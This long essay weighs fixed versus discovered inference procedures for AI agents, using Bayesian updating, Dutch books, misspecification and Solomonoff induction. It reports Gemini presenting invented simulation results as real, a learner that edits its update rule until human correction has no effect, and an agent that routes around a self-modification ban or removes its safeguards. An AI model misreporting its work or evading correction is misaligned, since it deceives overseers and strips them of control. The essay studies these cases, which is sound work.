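# Should an AI agent be constrained to a fixed inference procedure?

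## What can be fixed in an agent's reasoning

An AI agent's inference procedure is the method by which it turns evidence and computation into beliefs. A spam filter that multiplies word frequencies has one, and so does a language model that writes several pages of argument before it answers. The procedure is fixed if designers choose it in advance and bar the agent from replacing it, whatever it learns. Designers can instead let the agent adopt discovered procedures, which are reasoning methods that the agent or its training process found and no designer wrote. Probability theory offers an obvious candidate for a fixed procedure, Bayesian updating. The choice also matters to AI safety research, because an agent that is free to change its own reasoning may become hard to understand and correct.

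AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, has already found a faster method than the one its designers gave it. It uses Gemini language models to propose programs, runs and scores them with automated evaluators, and builds on the ones that score well. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication inside Gemini, which sped up the models it runs on. The operation became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Designers who had ruled out any change to the agent's own machinery would have lost that gain. The change was easy to accept because a program can check whether a matrix product is right. A change in how an agent weighs evidence is harder to check, and how worrying it is depends on which part of the reasoning changes.

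### Bayes's rule and one update

A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible explanations to which it gives some probability, and a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. When evidence E arrives, the agent computes a new probability for each hypothesis H by Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which the agent gets by summing P(E | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis in the class. P(H | E), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

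Suppose that one pump in 1,000 leaves a factory with a cracked seal, and that a test flags 99% of the cracked pumps and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 pumps, 100 are cracked, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 sound pumps. So only 99 of the 2,097 flagged pumps are cracked, or 4.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure: 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01998) = 0.047. If an inspector tests a flagged pump again, and the test's errors are independent from one run to the next, 0.047 becomes the new prior. A second flag then raises the probability of a crack to 0.71, and a third raises it to 0.99.

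Strict Bayesian updating also forbids changing beliefs by any method other than this arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the rule that degrees of belief ought to change "by and only by" conditioning on the new evidence. The "only" rules out revising a belief on a hunch, under pressure, or because another method looks quicker.

### Five separate decisions

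A designer can fix at least five things in the pump inspector's reasoning: the prior (with the hypothesis class it covers), the update rule, the algorithm that carries out the rule, the answer the algorithm should approximate, and the rule for accepting changes.

Freezing the prior sets only the agent's starting probabilities. With a prior of one in ten instead of one in 1,000, a single flag takes the inspector to 85%, so two agents with the same update rule can disagree widely after the same test until more results come in. Omitting a hypothesis from the class is more serious, because its probability is then zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. Suppose the sensor has jammed and flags every pump. If the class holds only "cracked" and "sound", three flags leave the inspector 99% sure of a crack, and further flags will never lead the inspector to suspect the sensor.

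Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) faced this difficulty in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where they had language models play Twenty Questions about animals. No model can list every animal with a probability attached, so in each round they let the model add new candidates and drop those that fitted the answers badly. They call this a necessary deviation from strict updating, which could never add an animal missing from the opening list.

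The update rule is a separate choice, and strict conditioning is only one option. Suppose the inspector glimpses the warning lamp in bad light and is 80% sure that it lit up. Strict conditioning cannot take "80% sure" as an input, because it requires the agent to treat some piece of evidence as certain. Under a more flexible rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the agent calculates the posterior for each case, lit and unlit, and weights the two by how sure it is of each. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.047 plus 0.2 times a negligible number, or about 3.8%. An agent with a fixed strict rule cannot switch to Jeffrey's, even when its designers would have wanted it to.

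Fixing an update rule does not fix the algorithm used to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks conditioning into steps (set the excluded possibilities to zero, rescale the rest so that they sum to one, recompute everything else) but requires only that beliefs change *as if* the agent had followed them, so other procedures with the same effect will do. The inspector could work with odds. A flag is 49.5 times as likely from a cracked pump as from a sound one, so a single multiplication turns odds of 1 to 999 into 49.5 to 999, which is 4.7% again. Or it could estimate the probability by simulating a million pumps. About 21,000 of them would get a flag, and the cracked share among those would be within 0.003 of the true value in roughly nineteen runs out of twenty. A designer who fixes the algorithm as well as the rule also determines how long the agent takes and what an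 overseer will find when examining how it works. AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication was a change of algorithm.

A designer can also fix only the answer the agent should approximate. Filbry and colleagues tested something close to this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They invented classes of protein with hidden attributes, gave the model the full statistical description, an even prior and two experimental results, and asked for the posterior. No formula gives the posterior, so they computed a reference answer by simulation.

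| Protein class | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, simulation forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Using reasoning alone, the model worked out that it needed Monte Carlo sampling (drawing many random cases and averaging over them), but it had no way to run any and reported invented results as though it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough arguments about signs and averages and gave a probability of exactly zero to two hypotheses that were still possible. With access to Python, and without being told which method to use, it wrote its own sampling program, drew a million cases per class, and came very close to the reference. The same pattern held on average over the wider set of invented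 worlds. However, the researchers could grade the outcome only because they had written the whole statistical model themselves, and an agent working on a real scientific question rarely has a known answer to check its work against.

The last part that can be fixed is the approval rule, the test that a proposed change of procedure must pass before it takes effect. Many self-improving agents keep this rule fixed but can change nearly everything it governs. They edit their own code, test the variants and keep whatever performs better. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) points out that a fixed evaluator or benchmark usually limits this process, because improvement stalls once the agent has learned everything the benchmark can measure.

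Letting an agent change one level of its reasoning can be far riskier than letting it change another. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. The learner can switch between several standard methods for adjusting the polynomial's coefficients, and it can also raise the polynomial's degree. Switching methods changes how it searches a set of curves, while raising the degree enlarges the set. If the designers cap the degree, the learner can still generalise from limited data. Without a cap, the set can grow too large for the learner to generalise from its data, even though each increase looked like an improvement when the learner made it. Wang and colleagues note that switching methods also carries risk, because a learner that chooses its method on thin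 evidence can overfit that choice.

Whether a procedure is fixed also depends on the time span and on what counts as part of the agent. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) illustrates the time span with the withdrawal reflex, which follows a constant rule over a few seconds but can change over longer periods as spinal circuits adapt or training alters it. When an external training program adjusts a neural network, the network does not modify itself, but a system that includes both does. Likewise, in Gemini's protein calculation, the agent did not change during the test if it is the network alone, but it acquired a new inference procedure in the middle of the task if it includes the Python tool.

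### The known-algorithm agent

The most thorough proposal for keeping an agent's reasoning fixed comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI that is built entirely from algorithms its builders understand and does not extensively modify itself. The AI's advantage might come from scale, such as running on a very large computing cluster. The builders would constantly monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve.

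The restriction was meant to simplify the safety problem. Builders of such an agent would have less trouble with reflective stability, the question of whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its present goals and ways of thinking. They could also more easily identify what the agent's goals refer to in its model of the world, and hold back dangerous capabilities. But the agent would lose whatever it could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knew how large that loss would be, or whether such an agent could be the first to reach a decisive level of capability. The article gives this uncertainty as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, did not confine its research to such designs.

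A ban on self-modification also does not fully prevent an agent from changing how it reasons. Humans cannot edit their own brain functions, but they built calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it. An agent that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think might likewise build a better reasoner from whatever is available, without changing its own code. Constant supervision might catch most such attempts but still miss some. Demski similarly argues in *Understanding Trust* that designing in safeguards at the start is not enough, because the agent must also have no motive to remove them later, either by changing itself or by manipulating people.

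A commenter on the Arbital article disputes whether the category marks out anything real, seeing no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems helping to design AI. The commenter argues that if people can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's adds no great new difficulty, and that forgoing their help means building inefficient AI and hoping that competitors do the same. A defender of the restricted design replies that AI systems which invent new algorithms will probably not help with alignment at all. The defender supports the restriction for one situation, where a well-resourced organisation can reach advanced AI with methods it can monitor and loses little by doing so. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a developer would lose by accepting the restriction, which the commenter expects to be a severe handicap.

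The reply also counts a neural network in training as a known algorithm, on the grounds that training does not change it beyond human understanding. This is hard to accept when the network is a large language model. Engineers wrote the fixed training procedure, but that procedure produced a method of weighing evidence that nobody wrote.

### Four positions and three effects

Some would fix the method, so that the agent always reasons by a procedure its designers wrote. Deepro Choudhury and colleagues did this in *BED-LLM* (2025) for a system that asks questions to narrow down a set of hypotheses. A language model proposes the hypotheses and estimates how likely each answer would be if a given hypothesis were true, and code outside the model combines those estimates into beliefs. Others would fix only an outer rule that chooses a reasoning method to suit the problem and the time available.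 A third position is to fix only the answer sought, usually the Bayesian posterior, and let the agent reach it by any route. A fourth is to let the method itself change, provided that each change passes an approval rule. *Hyperagents* (2026) allows extensive changes. Its agents can modify their whole program, which contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that rewrites agents, but the system still tests task-solving agents on the task itself.

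The positions differ in their effects on capability, interpretability and correctability. Capability covers how accurate the agent's beliefs are and how much computing time they take. Free reasoning compares better on capability as models improve. Choudhury and colleagues found that their fixed scheme beat a language model left to reason freely. But when Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison on Twenty Questions with three newer models, free reasoning matched the scheme and sometimes did better.

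Interpretability is how well humans can follow the reasoning, and a discovered procedure can be interpretable. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and the rule is code that engineers can read and debug. But a clear description of a method doesn't show that the model followed it. In the case of Gemini's imaginary simulation, the model described the method clearly and correctly but had not carried it out.

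Correctability is the degree to which humans can still change an agent's beliefs, goals or methods when they find a fault. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe how an agent could lose it without any visible decline. Their example is a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction. It gradually edits its own update rule until correction has almost no effect, while its task performance keeps improving.

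## What strict Bayesian updating guarantees and assumes

A designer who fixes an agent's inference method has to justify that method. One argument for strict Bayesian updating aims to show that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent that plans to update in some other way. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The philosopher David Lewis wrote a version of this argument as a course handout in 1972 and later printed it as *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 1999). Paul Teller, another philosopher, had published the argument in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

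### Betting before and after the evidence

Lewis assumes that an agent's probability for a claim is the price at which it would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* (Pettigrew, 2021) compares Bayes's rule with a rival that the philosopher Igor Douven has defended, which adds a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. The paper's example is an urn of three balls that is either violet-rich (two violet, one green) or green-rich (two green, one violet), and an agent that gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. After one violet draw, Bayes's rule puts the probability of a violet-rich urn at 2/3, while Douven's rule, with a bonus of 1/6, puts it at 3/4.

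A bookmaker who knows that the agent follows Douven's rule can exploit it as follows:

1. Before the draw, the bookmaker buys two bets from the agent. One pays $24 if the urn is violet-rich and the draw is violet. The agent gives that a probability of 1/3, so it sells the bet for $8. The other pays $16 if the draw is green, and the agent sells that for $8 as well.
2. If the draw is green, the agent pays out the $16 it has just taken and breaks even.
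3. If the draw is violet, the agent now gives the violet-rich urn a probability of 3/4, so it will pay $18 for a bet that returns $24 if the urn is violet-rich. This bet cancels the one it sold earlier. The agent has taken $16 and paid $18, and it loses $2 whatever is in the urn.

To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a side bet in which the agent wins $1 on violet and loses $1 on green. The agent considers this bet fair, but ends up $1 down after either draw. If it had moved its probability to 2/3, it would have paid $16 in the last step and broken even. The bookmaker reverses the trades if the agent's rule moves the probability too little.

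Lewis did not think anyone should live in fear of such bookmakers. The loss matters because it shows that the agent holds two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. Before the draw, the agent prices the violet-rich bet at $16 conditional on violet coming up, but when violet does come up, it pays $18. An AI agent with this fault might make a plan today and pay to undo it tomorrow, even though the plan had allowed for everything that happened.

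The argument has some gaps. The bookmaker must know in advance which way the agent will depart from Bayes's rule. Lewis granted this, but replied that an agent that cannot tell how an experience would change its beliefs is irrational in a different way. The theorem also assumes that the pieces of evidence the agent might receive are mutually exclusive. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that agents that do not conditionalise can escape the loss if that assumption fails.

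*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* raises a broader doubt about this type of argument, which also supports the reflection principle. That principle says an agent should already hold the beliefs it expects to hold later, and it has convincing counterexamples. Someone who expects to feel fit to drive after six drinks should not take that as a reason to believe now that they will be fit. Because this type of argument can support a bad principle, its support for any principle is limited.

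### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, asked which rule an agent should expect to serve it best in purely intellectual terms, such as the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose the penalty for a belief is the square of its distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Before the draw, the agent with the urn thinks that if violet comes up, the urn is violet-rich with probability 2/3. If it plans to answer 2/3 in that case, it expects a penalty of 2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.222. If it plans to answer 3/4, it expects 2/3 × (1/4)² + 1/3 × (3/4)² = 0.229. An answer of 2/3 has the lowest expected penalty.

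The general proof repeats this step for everything the agent might learn. It needs a strictly proper scoring method, such as the squared penalty, under which an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. For each possible piece of evidence E, the agent judges its plans by its prior probabilities conditional on E, so its best plan is to adopt those probabilities. Averaging over every possible E then gives strict updating the best expected score. Pettigrew extends the result to a lifetime of updates, however the agent weighs early accuracy against late accuracy. A parallel proof shows that an agent also expects to make the best choices if it updates by Bayes's rule, provided that it always learns from its evidence which decision it faces.

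These theorems are about what the agent expects, but Douven tested how often each rule produces the more accurate beliefs. For each possible mix of colours in a ten-ball urn, he simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 draws. At all five points where he compared the two rules, his own was more likely to be the more accurate. But its losses were much larger than its wins, so Bayes's rule was still better on average. Pettigrew compares preferring Douven's rule to giving a patient a drug with three equally likely outcomes, two slight improvements and one disaster. He also gives a theorem that does not rely on the agent's expectations. For any prior paired with a non-Bayesian rule, some other prior paired with Bayes's rule has greater total accuracy in every possible world.

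Even so, the update rule constrains an agent very little if the agent can start from any prior. Douven showed that for any updating rule, there is a substitute prior from which Bayes's rule gives the same beliefs after the next piece of evidence. In the urn example, an agent can obey Bayes's rule and still reach 3/4 by assuming that a violet-rich urn yields violet three times in four. Pettigrew objects that this assumption contradicts the known chances, since two balls in three are violet. The objection is good for urns, but someone inspecting an agent that works on an open scientific question will often not know the chances. A designer who wants the update rule to restrict the agent must therefore fix the prior too.

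### A guarantee for any data

A result about prediction holds for whatever data arrive, even if the agent's prior was foolish. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof. Suppose an agent has a pool of predictors, each of which gives a probability for every next observation. Predictor i starts with a prior weight w(i), and the weights sum to at most 1. Multiplying predictor i's successive predictions together gives μᵢ(x), its probability for the whole sequence x. The Bayesian mixture gives that sequence the weighted sum of these probabilities:

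ξ(x) = Σ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

Predicting with ξ is equivalent to updating the weights by Bayes's rule after each observation and averaging the predictors' forecasts.

The score is logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what happened loses −log p, so with logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on x is −log μᵢ(x) for predictor i and −log ξ(x) for the mixture. The mixture's regret against predictor i, which is how much worse it scores on the same data, is the difference:

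regret = −log ξ(x) + log μᵢ(x) = −log [ξ(x) / μᵢ(x)]

No term in the sum ξ(x) is negative, and one of the terms is w(i) × μᵢ(x). So ξ(x) is at least w(i) × μᵢ(x), the ratio in brackets is at least w(i), and

regret ≤ −log w(i)

A predictor with a prior weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence. This bound holds even if none of the predictors is true. If one of them is true, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, by a separate theorem. Any algorithm could beat a mixture over all computable predictors by at most a constant number of bits, but no computer can run that mixture.

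### A coin outside the hypothesis class

The bound compares the mixture only with predictors in its own pool. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, uses a coin with ever longer runs to show how badly an agent can do when its pool is too small. Suppose the agent treats the flips as independent and gives a prior of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time and that it lands heads 1/3 of the time. The coin then gives 1 head, 5 tails, 25 heads and 125 tails. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The table compares the agent with a crude predictor that starts at 50% and afterwards gives a probability of 0.9 to the last outcome repeating.

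| After this run | Odds, heads-heavy to tails-heavy | Mixture's probability of heads next | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Repeat rule's total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 2:1 | 56% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 tails | 1:16 | 35% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 25 heads | 2²¹:1 | 67% | 24.1 | 11.9 |
| 125 tails | 1:2¹⁰⁴ | 33% | 118.3 | 34.1 |

When the last run begins, the agent favours the heads-heavy hypothesis by about two million to one, and it needs 21 tails in a row to return to even odds. By the end, it favours the tails-heavy hypothesis by even longer odds. The regret bound still holds exactly, because the tails-heavy hypothesis alone would have lost 117.3 bits, one bit less than the mixture, and a prior weight of 1/2 allows one bit of regret. The problem is the pool of hypotheses, since the agent would still have lost 91 bits if it could have switched to the better of the two before every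 flip.

If the coin is fair, this agent's posterior never settles. The surplus of heads over tails returns to zero infinitely often, so the posterior keeps swinging from one hypothesis to the other. Demski notes that the agent would predict better if it stayed at 50:50, but strict updating gives the thousandth swing as much weight as the first.

A Bayesian can answer that the pool should have been larger. If the designer had included the repeat rule with a weight of only 1/1,000, the bound would have capped the loss at about 44 bits, and the rule would have held about 83% of the posterior by the end of the 25 heads. But the designer has to think of the rule beforehand. Lewis recognised this limit and imagined someone who divides their belief between three hypotheses and "none of the above", then notices a fourth that is far better than the rest. That person would be wise to move some belief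 to the fourth, although no new evidence has arrived. Lewis's ideal reasoner never faces this situation because it made all such discoveries "in his cradle", and Lewis wrote that the rest of us would be unwise to copy it.

### When every model is slightly wrong

The coin obviously broke the agent's assumptions, but Bayesian updating can also fail when a hypothesis class is only slightly wrong, a case where statisticians often hope it will at least settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that it can fail to do so in ordinary linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of input variables.

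They generated data in which the outcome depended on four variables, and gave the learner linear models with 0 to 50 variables, or 0 to 100 in a second version. In the control experiment, the outcomes had random noise with a constant variance of 1/40, as the models assumed. In the other experiment, each observation had a 50% chance of being exactly zero in every variable and in the outcome, with no noise. The remaining observations had twice the usual noise variance, which kept the overall average the same. The zeros lay exactly on the line that the learner was trying to find, so they looked harmless. The learner still had a model with the right four variables and coefficients, and that model's only false assumption was that the noise variance was constant.

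Bayesian updating performed excellently in the control experiment, and raising the limit from 50 variables to 100 made no difference. When half the data points were zeros, it put most of the probability on models with many irrelevant variables and predicted badly, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and more slowly with 100 variables than with 50. The graphs for the 50-variable experiment with zeros show averages over 30 runs.

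This is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns logarithmic loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the mixture did very well on that measure and even beat the best single model in the class, because an average of many models can behave quite differently from any one of them. But they wanted predictions with a small squared error, and the mixture did badly on that measure. A guarantee about one measure can therefore be of little use to someone who cares about another.

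Their repair is a tempered update, which raises the likelihood to a power η before multiplying it by the prior:

new P(H) ∝ P(E | H)^η × P(H)

With η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. In the pump example, the probability of a crack after one flag would be about 0.5% with η = 0.4, instead of 4.7%.

The difficulty is choosing η. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected loss when a single model, drawn at random from the tempered posterior, predicts the next point. It keeps the value with the lowest total loss. In an introductory example with 100 data points, that value was about 0.4. Choosing η by Bayes's rule, which scores the average of the models, tends to give a value near 1, and the problem remains. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard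 updating in the control experiment and far better when half the points were zeros. In that second case, it needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable because half of them carried almost no information.

The authors admit that they chose their example "evilly", and they leave open how often real data cause the same failure. Tempering also cannot supply a missing hypothesis. In the coin example, η = 0.4 would have left the agent about 340 to 1 in favour of heads after the third run, instead of two million to one. It would still have needed 21 tails to return to even odds, and it could never have given tails a probability above 2/3.

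Tempering breaks Bayes's rule, but *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) explains why the betting and accuracy arguments for that rule don't apply when every hypothesis is false. Both arguments treat the prior and the likelihood as parts of one probability distribution, which makes sense if the agent is asking which hypothesis is true. If none is true, the agent can only ask which is best for some purpose, and the likelihood may then measure the wrong thing. Someone who wants to keep the largest error small, for example, should favour the hypothesis whose largest error on past data is smallest, even if another has a higher likelihood. SafeBayes can itself be a fixed procedure, since its designers wrote every step, but an agent locked into strict updating could not use it.

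### Mistakes that stay in the system

Strict updating also assumes that the agent has applied it correctly so far. Suppose a software fault puts the pump inspector at 47% after the first flag instead of 4.7%. A second flag should bring the probability of a crack to 71%, but updating from 47% brings it to 98%. Meacham observes in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that, under the standard rule, the agent either must build on its mistake or has no instruction for correcting it. Under the alternative that Meacham examines, the agent keeps a permanent starting function, the ur-prior, and conditions it on its total evidence each time. The inspector would start again from 0.1%, apply both flags, and reach 71%. The two versions agree as long as nothing goes wrong. For an agent that people may need to repair, the ur-prior version looks better, although the agent must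 store all its evidence or an adequate summary of it.

### Jeffrey's objection

Richard Jeffrey, whose rule for uncertain evidence appeared earlier, rejected two assumptions behind strict updating. The first is that learning always makes the agent certain of something, and the second, called rigidity, is that probabilities conditional on the evidence stay the same while the agent learns. Jeffrey wrote that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots" (quoted in Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*). On this view, which he called radical probabilism, conditioning is only one of many legitimate ways to learn.

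Jeffrey's own rule drops the demand for certainty but keeps rigidity. In symbols, with c as the new probability of B:

new P(A) = c × P(A | B) + (1 − c) × P(A | not B)

Suppose the inspector thinks a pump has a 40% chance of having both a cracked seal and a puddle beneath it, a 40% chance of having neither, a 10% chance of having only the cracked seal, and a 10% chance of having only the puddle. A blurred photograph of the floor then raises the probability of a puddle from 50% to 60%. The probability of a cracked seal is 80% if there is a puddle and 20% if there isn't, so its new probability is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%.

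Next, a blurred photograph of the seal leads the inspector to put the probability of a crack at 60%. The same rule then raises the probability of a puddle to 62.3%. If the photographs had arrived in the opposite order, the probability of a crack would have ended at 62.3% and that of a puddle at 60%. Jeffrey regarded this dependence on order as a defect.

Demski restates the idea in terms of virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended. The agent records how strongly the experience favours one answer over the other, rather than where a probability should end up. Each photograph, taken alone, moves even odds to 60:40, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3:2. The agent multiplies its odds by these ratios, as it would with ordinary evidence. The probabilities of the crack and the puddle then both end at 65.6%, whichever photograph comes first, because multiplication gives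 the same result in any order. The method also lets an agent use an expert's verdict without knowing the tests behind it, provided the verdict is independent of what the agent already knows.

A Bayesian can reply that the agent should condition on having received a message. The inspector may be unsure about the puddle but can be certain that a particular image file arrived. If 30% of pumps with puddles and 20% of pumps without them produce an image like that one, ordinary conditioning gives the same 3:2 ratio and the same answer. Lewis thought Jeffrey's advice was right for fallible people, and meant his own for an idealised reasoner who can't mistake the evidence. Software is closer to that ideal than a person is, because engineers can define where data enter the program and check that they arrive intact.

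The same reply deals with a recent objection to rigidity. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) imagines that Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and that someone has bet on three heads. The bettor learns that at least one of the first two coins landed heads. Conditioning on that sentence gives three heads a probability of 1/6, which is correct if the bettor read a sign saying that the two coins did not both land tails. But if the bettor saw the left-hand coin land heads and could not tell whether it was Al's or Betty's, the right answer is 1/4, since the other two coins must still both land heads. A Bayesian can get 1/4 by conditioning on the sight of the left-hand coin instead of on the sentence. Yablo accepts that such a description of the evidence may exist, but doubts that reasoners can consciously work with it.

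This reply requires the agent's prior to cover the channel as well as the world. The prior must include probabilities for blurred images, faulty cameras and tampered files. If it omits the true fault, the agent has the same problem as the agent with two hypotheses about a coin. Still, for an AI system with clean digital inputs, Jeffrey's doubt that observations are certain seems the weaker of his two objections.

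Rigidity is harder to defend once an agent can change its mind by thinking. Suppose it spends an hour testing a large number and becomes 90% sure that the number is prime. It has observed nothing new about the world, and it could not have known the result before doing the work. Lewis called it irrational not to know how one would respond to an experience, but Demski doesn't think it is irrational to be unable to predict the result of a calculation. If a bookmaker can't predict the result either, they can't set up the trades.

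Radical probabilism still places limits on such an agent. Its current probability for a claim should equal the probability it expects, on average, to assign later, because otherwise it could improve its beliefs immediately. Huttegger calls this the martingale principle. Demski adds that the agent's beliefs must not swing back and forth forever, since a bookmaker could buy bets from it whenever its probability was low and sell them back whenever it was high. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, meets requirements of this kind without strict updating. One can describe any change of mind as a response to virtual evidence, unless it raises a probability from zero. But an agent that changed its mind after an hour of calculation would have to work out the likelihood ratio from its new belief, so Bayes's rule would not have told it what to believe.

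## Limits on every fixed procedure

The agent with two hypotheses about a coin failed because its pool was too small. A larger pool can catch more patterns, but in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no procedure that runs on a computer can catch every pattern a computer could generate. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher, who wanted a formula for how strongly past observations support a prediction. The proof covers every other computable way of predicting too.

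### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose that the observations are bits. A predictor is computable if a program can work out its probability for the next bit in a finite time, whatever the bits so far. Likewise, a sequence is computable if a program can print it one bit after another. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Putnam's proof, which builds a bad sequence for any computable predictor:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far. At the start there are none.
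2. Write down whichever next bit the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. If both bits got exactly 1/2, write 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and carry out these steps. The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so it loses at least one bit of logarithmic loss at each step, and its total loss grows without limit. Another predictor that runs the same three steps can compute each bit in advance and have zero loss.

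Laplace's rule is a simple predictor to test this on. It sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

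The sequence alternates forever. After 1,000 bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

A designer could patch this by mixing Laplace's rule, in equal parts, with a rule that gives probability 1 to the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The mixture gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 3/4, so the construction writes 1. That eliminates the alternating rule and leaves only Laplace's rule to work against. The new sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and it alternates from the third bit onwards. A version of the alternating rule that tolerated some errors would handle this sequence, but the improved mixture would still be a computable predictor, so the construction would produce another sequence that it predicts badly.

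The sequences that defeat a predictor need not be as exotic as Putnam's example, a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap doubted that such patterns matter and replied that no physicist would take this law seriously, which is a fair point about physics. But Shane Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every computable predictor fails on a sequence about as simple as itself, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program. The program for the bad sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its answers. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore need a program of roughly n bits or more.

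Predictors close to that minimum size exist. Legg's example stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever, and uses that number to determine when it has found all of them. But no general method can calculate the number, so a designer could not simply write the predictor down. Legg also shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

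### The universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. This predictor, called Solomonoff induction, mixes the predictions of all programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The regret bound then applies to every predictor in the mixture.

The simplest version would mix all the computable predictors. It would learn every computable pattern, so by Putnam's theorem no computer can run it. A computer can't compile the list of predictors, because some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no program can reliably identify them in advance.

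Levin's version therefore includes the unreliable programs. If a program may stop printing after some string, the probabilities of the string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The difference is the probability that the program prints nothing more. A computer can still approximate each of these probabilities with estimates that rise toward it. It can also list all the programs, and the mixture over this larger class belongs to the class, so Levin's version seemed to escape Putnam's argument.

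However, a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, the probability of the string with a 1 added divided by the probability of the string alone. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, so the predicted chance of a 1 is 50%. More computing might raise the second estimate to 0.08, which lowers the prediction to 25%. Still more might then raise the first estimate to 0.06, which raises the prediction to 75%. The prediction eventually settles, but there is no general way to know when it has.

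Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concluded that Levin's strategy "still succumbs to diagonalization". Suppose a computer could approximate the mixture's predictions from below. Then a program could print 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, print a single 0, and start again. The mixture would predict wrongly infinitely often on this computable sequence, although it is supposed to learn every such sequence. So a computer can only produce estimates that converge in the limit. If designers accept every predictor that meets this weaker standard, Putnam's original argument applies to the wider class too, and no predictor in it is best. The same is true at every higher level.

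Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter is just as negative, and it adds a practical objection. An agent that has to act can't wait forever for its estimates to settle. If a program decides when to stop waiting, the agent is a computable predictor and is no longer universal, and if no program could make that decision, the agent can't be built. He also asks why anyone willing to accept an uncomputable ideal should prefer Levin's version to the simple mixture over computable predictors, whose assumption about the world is more natural.

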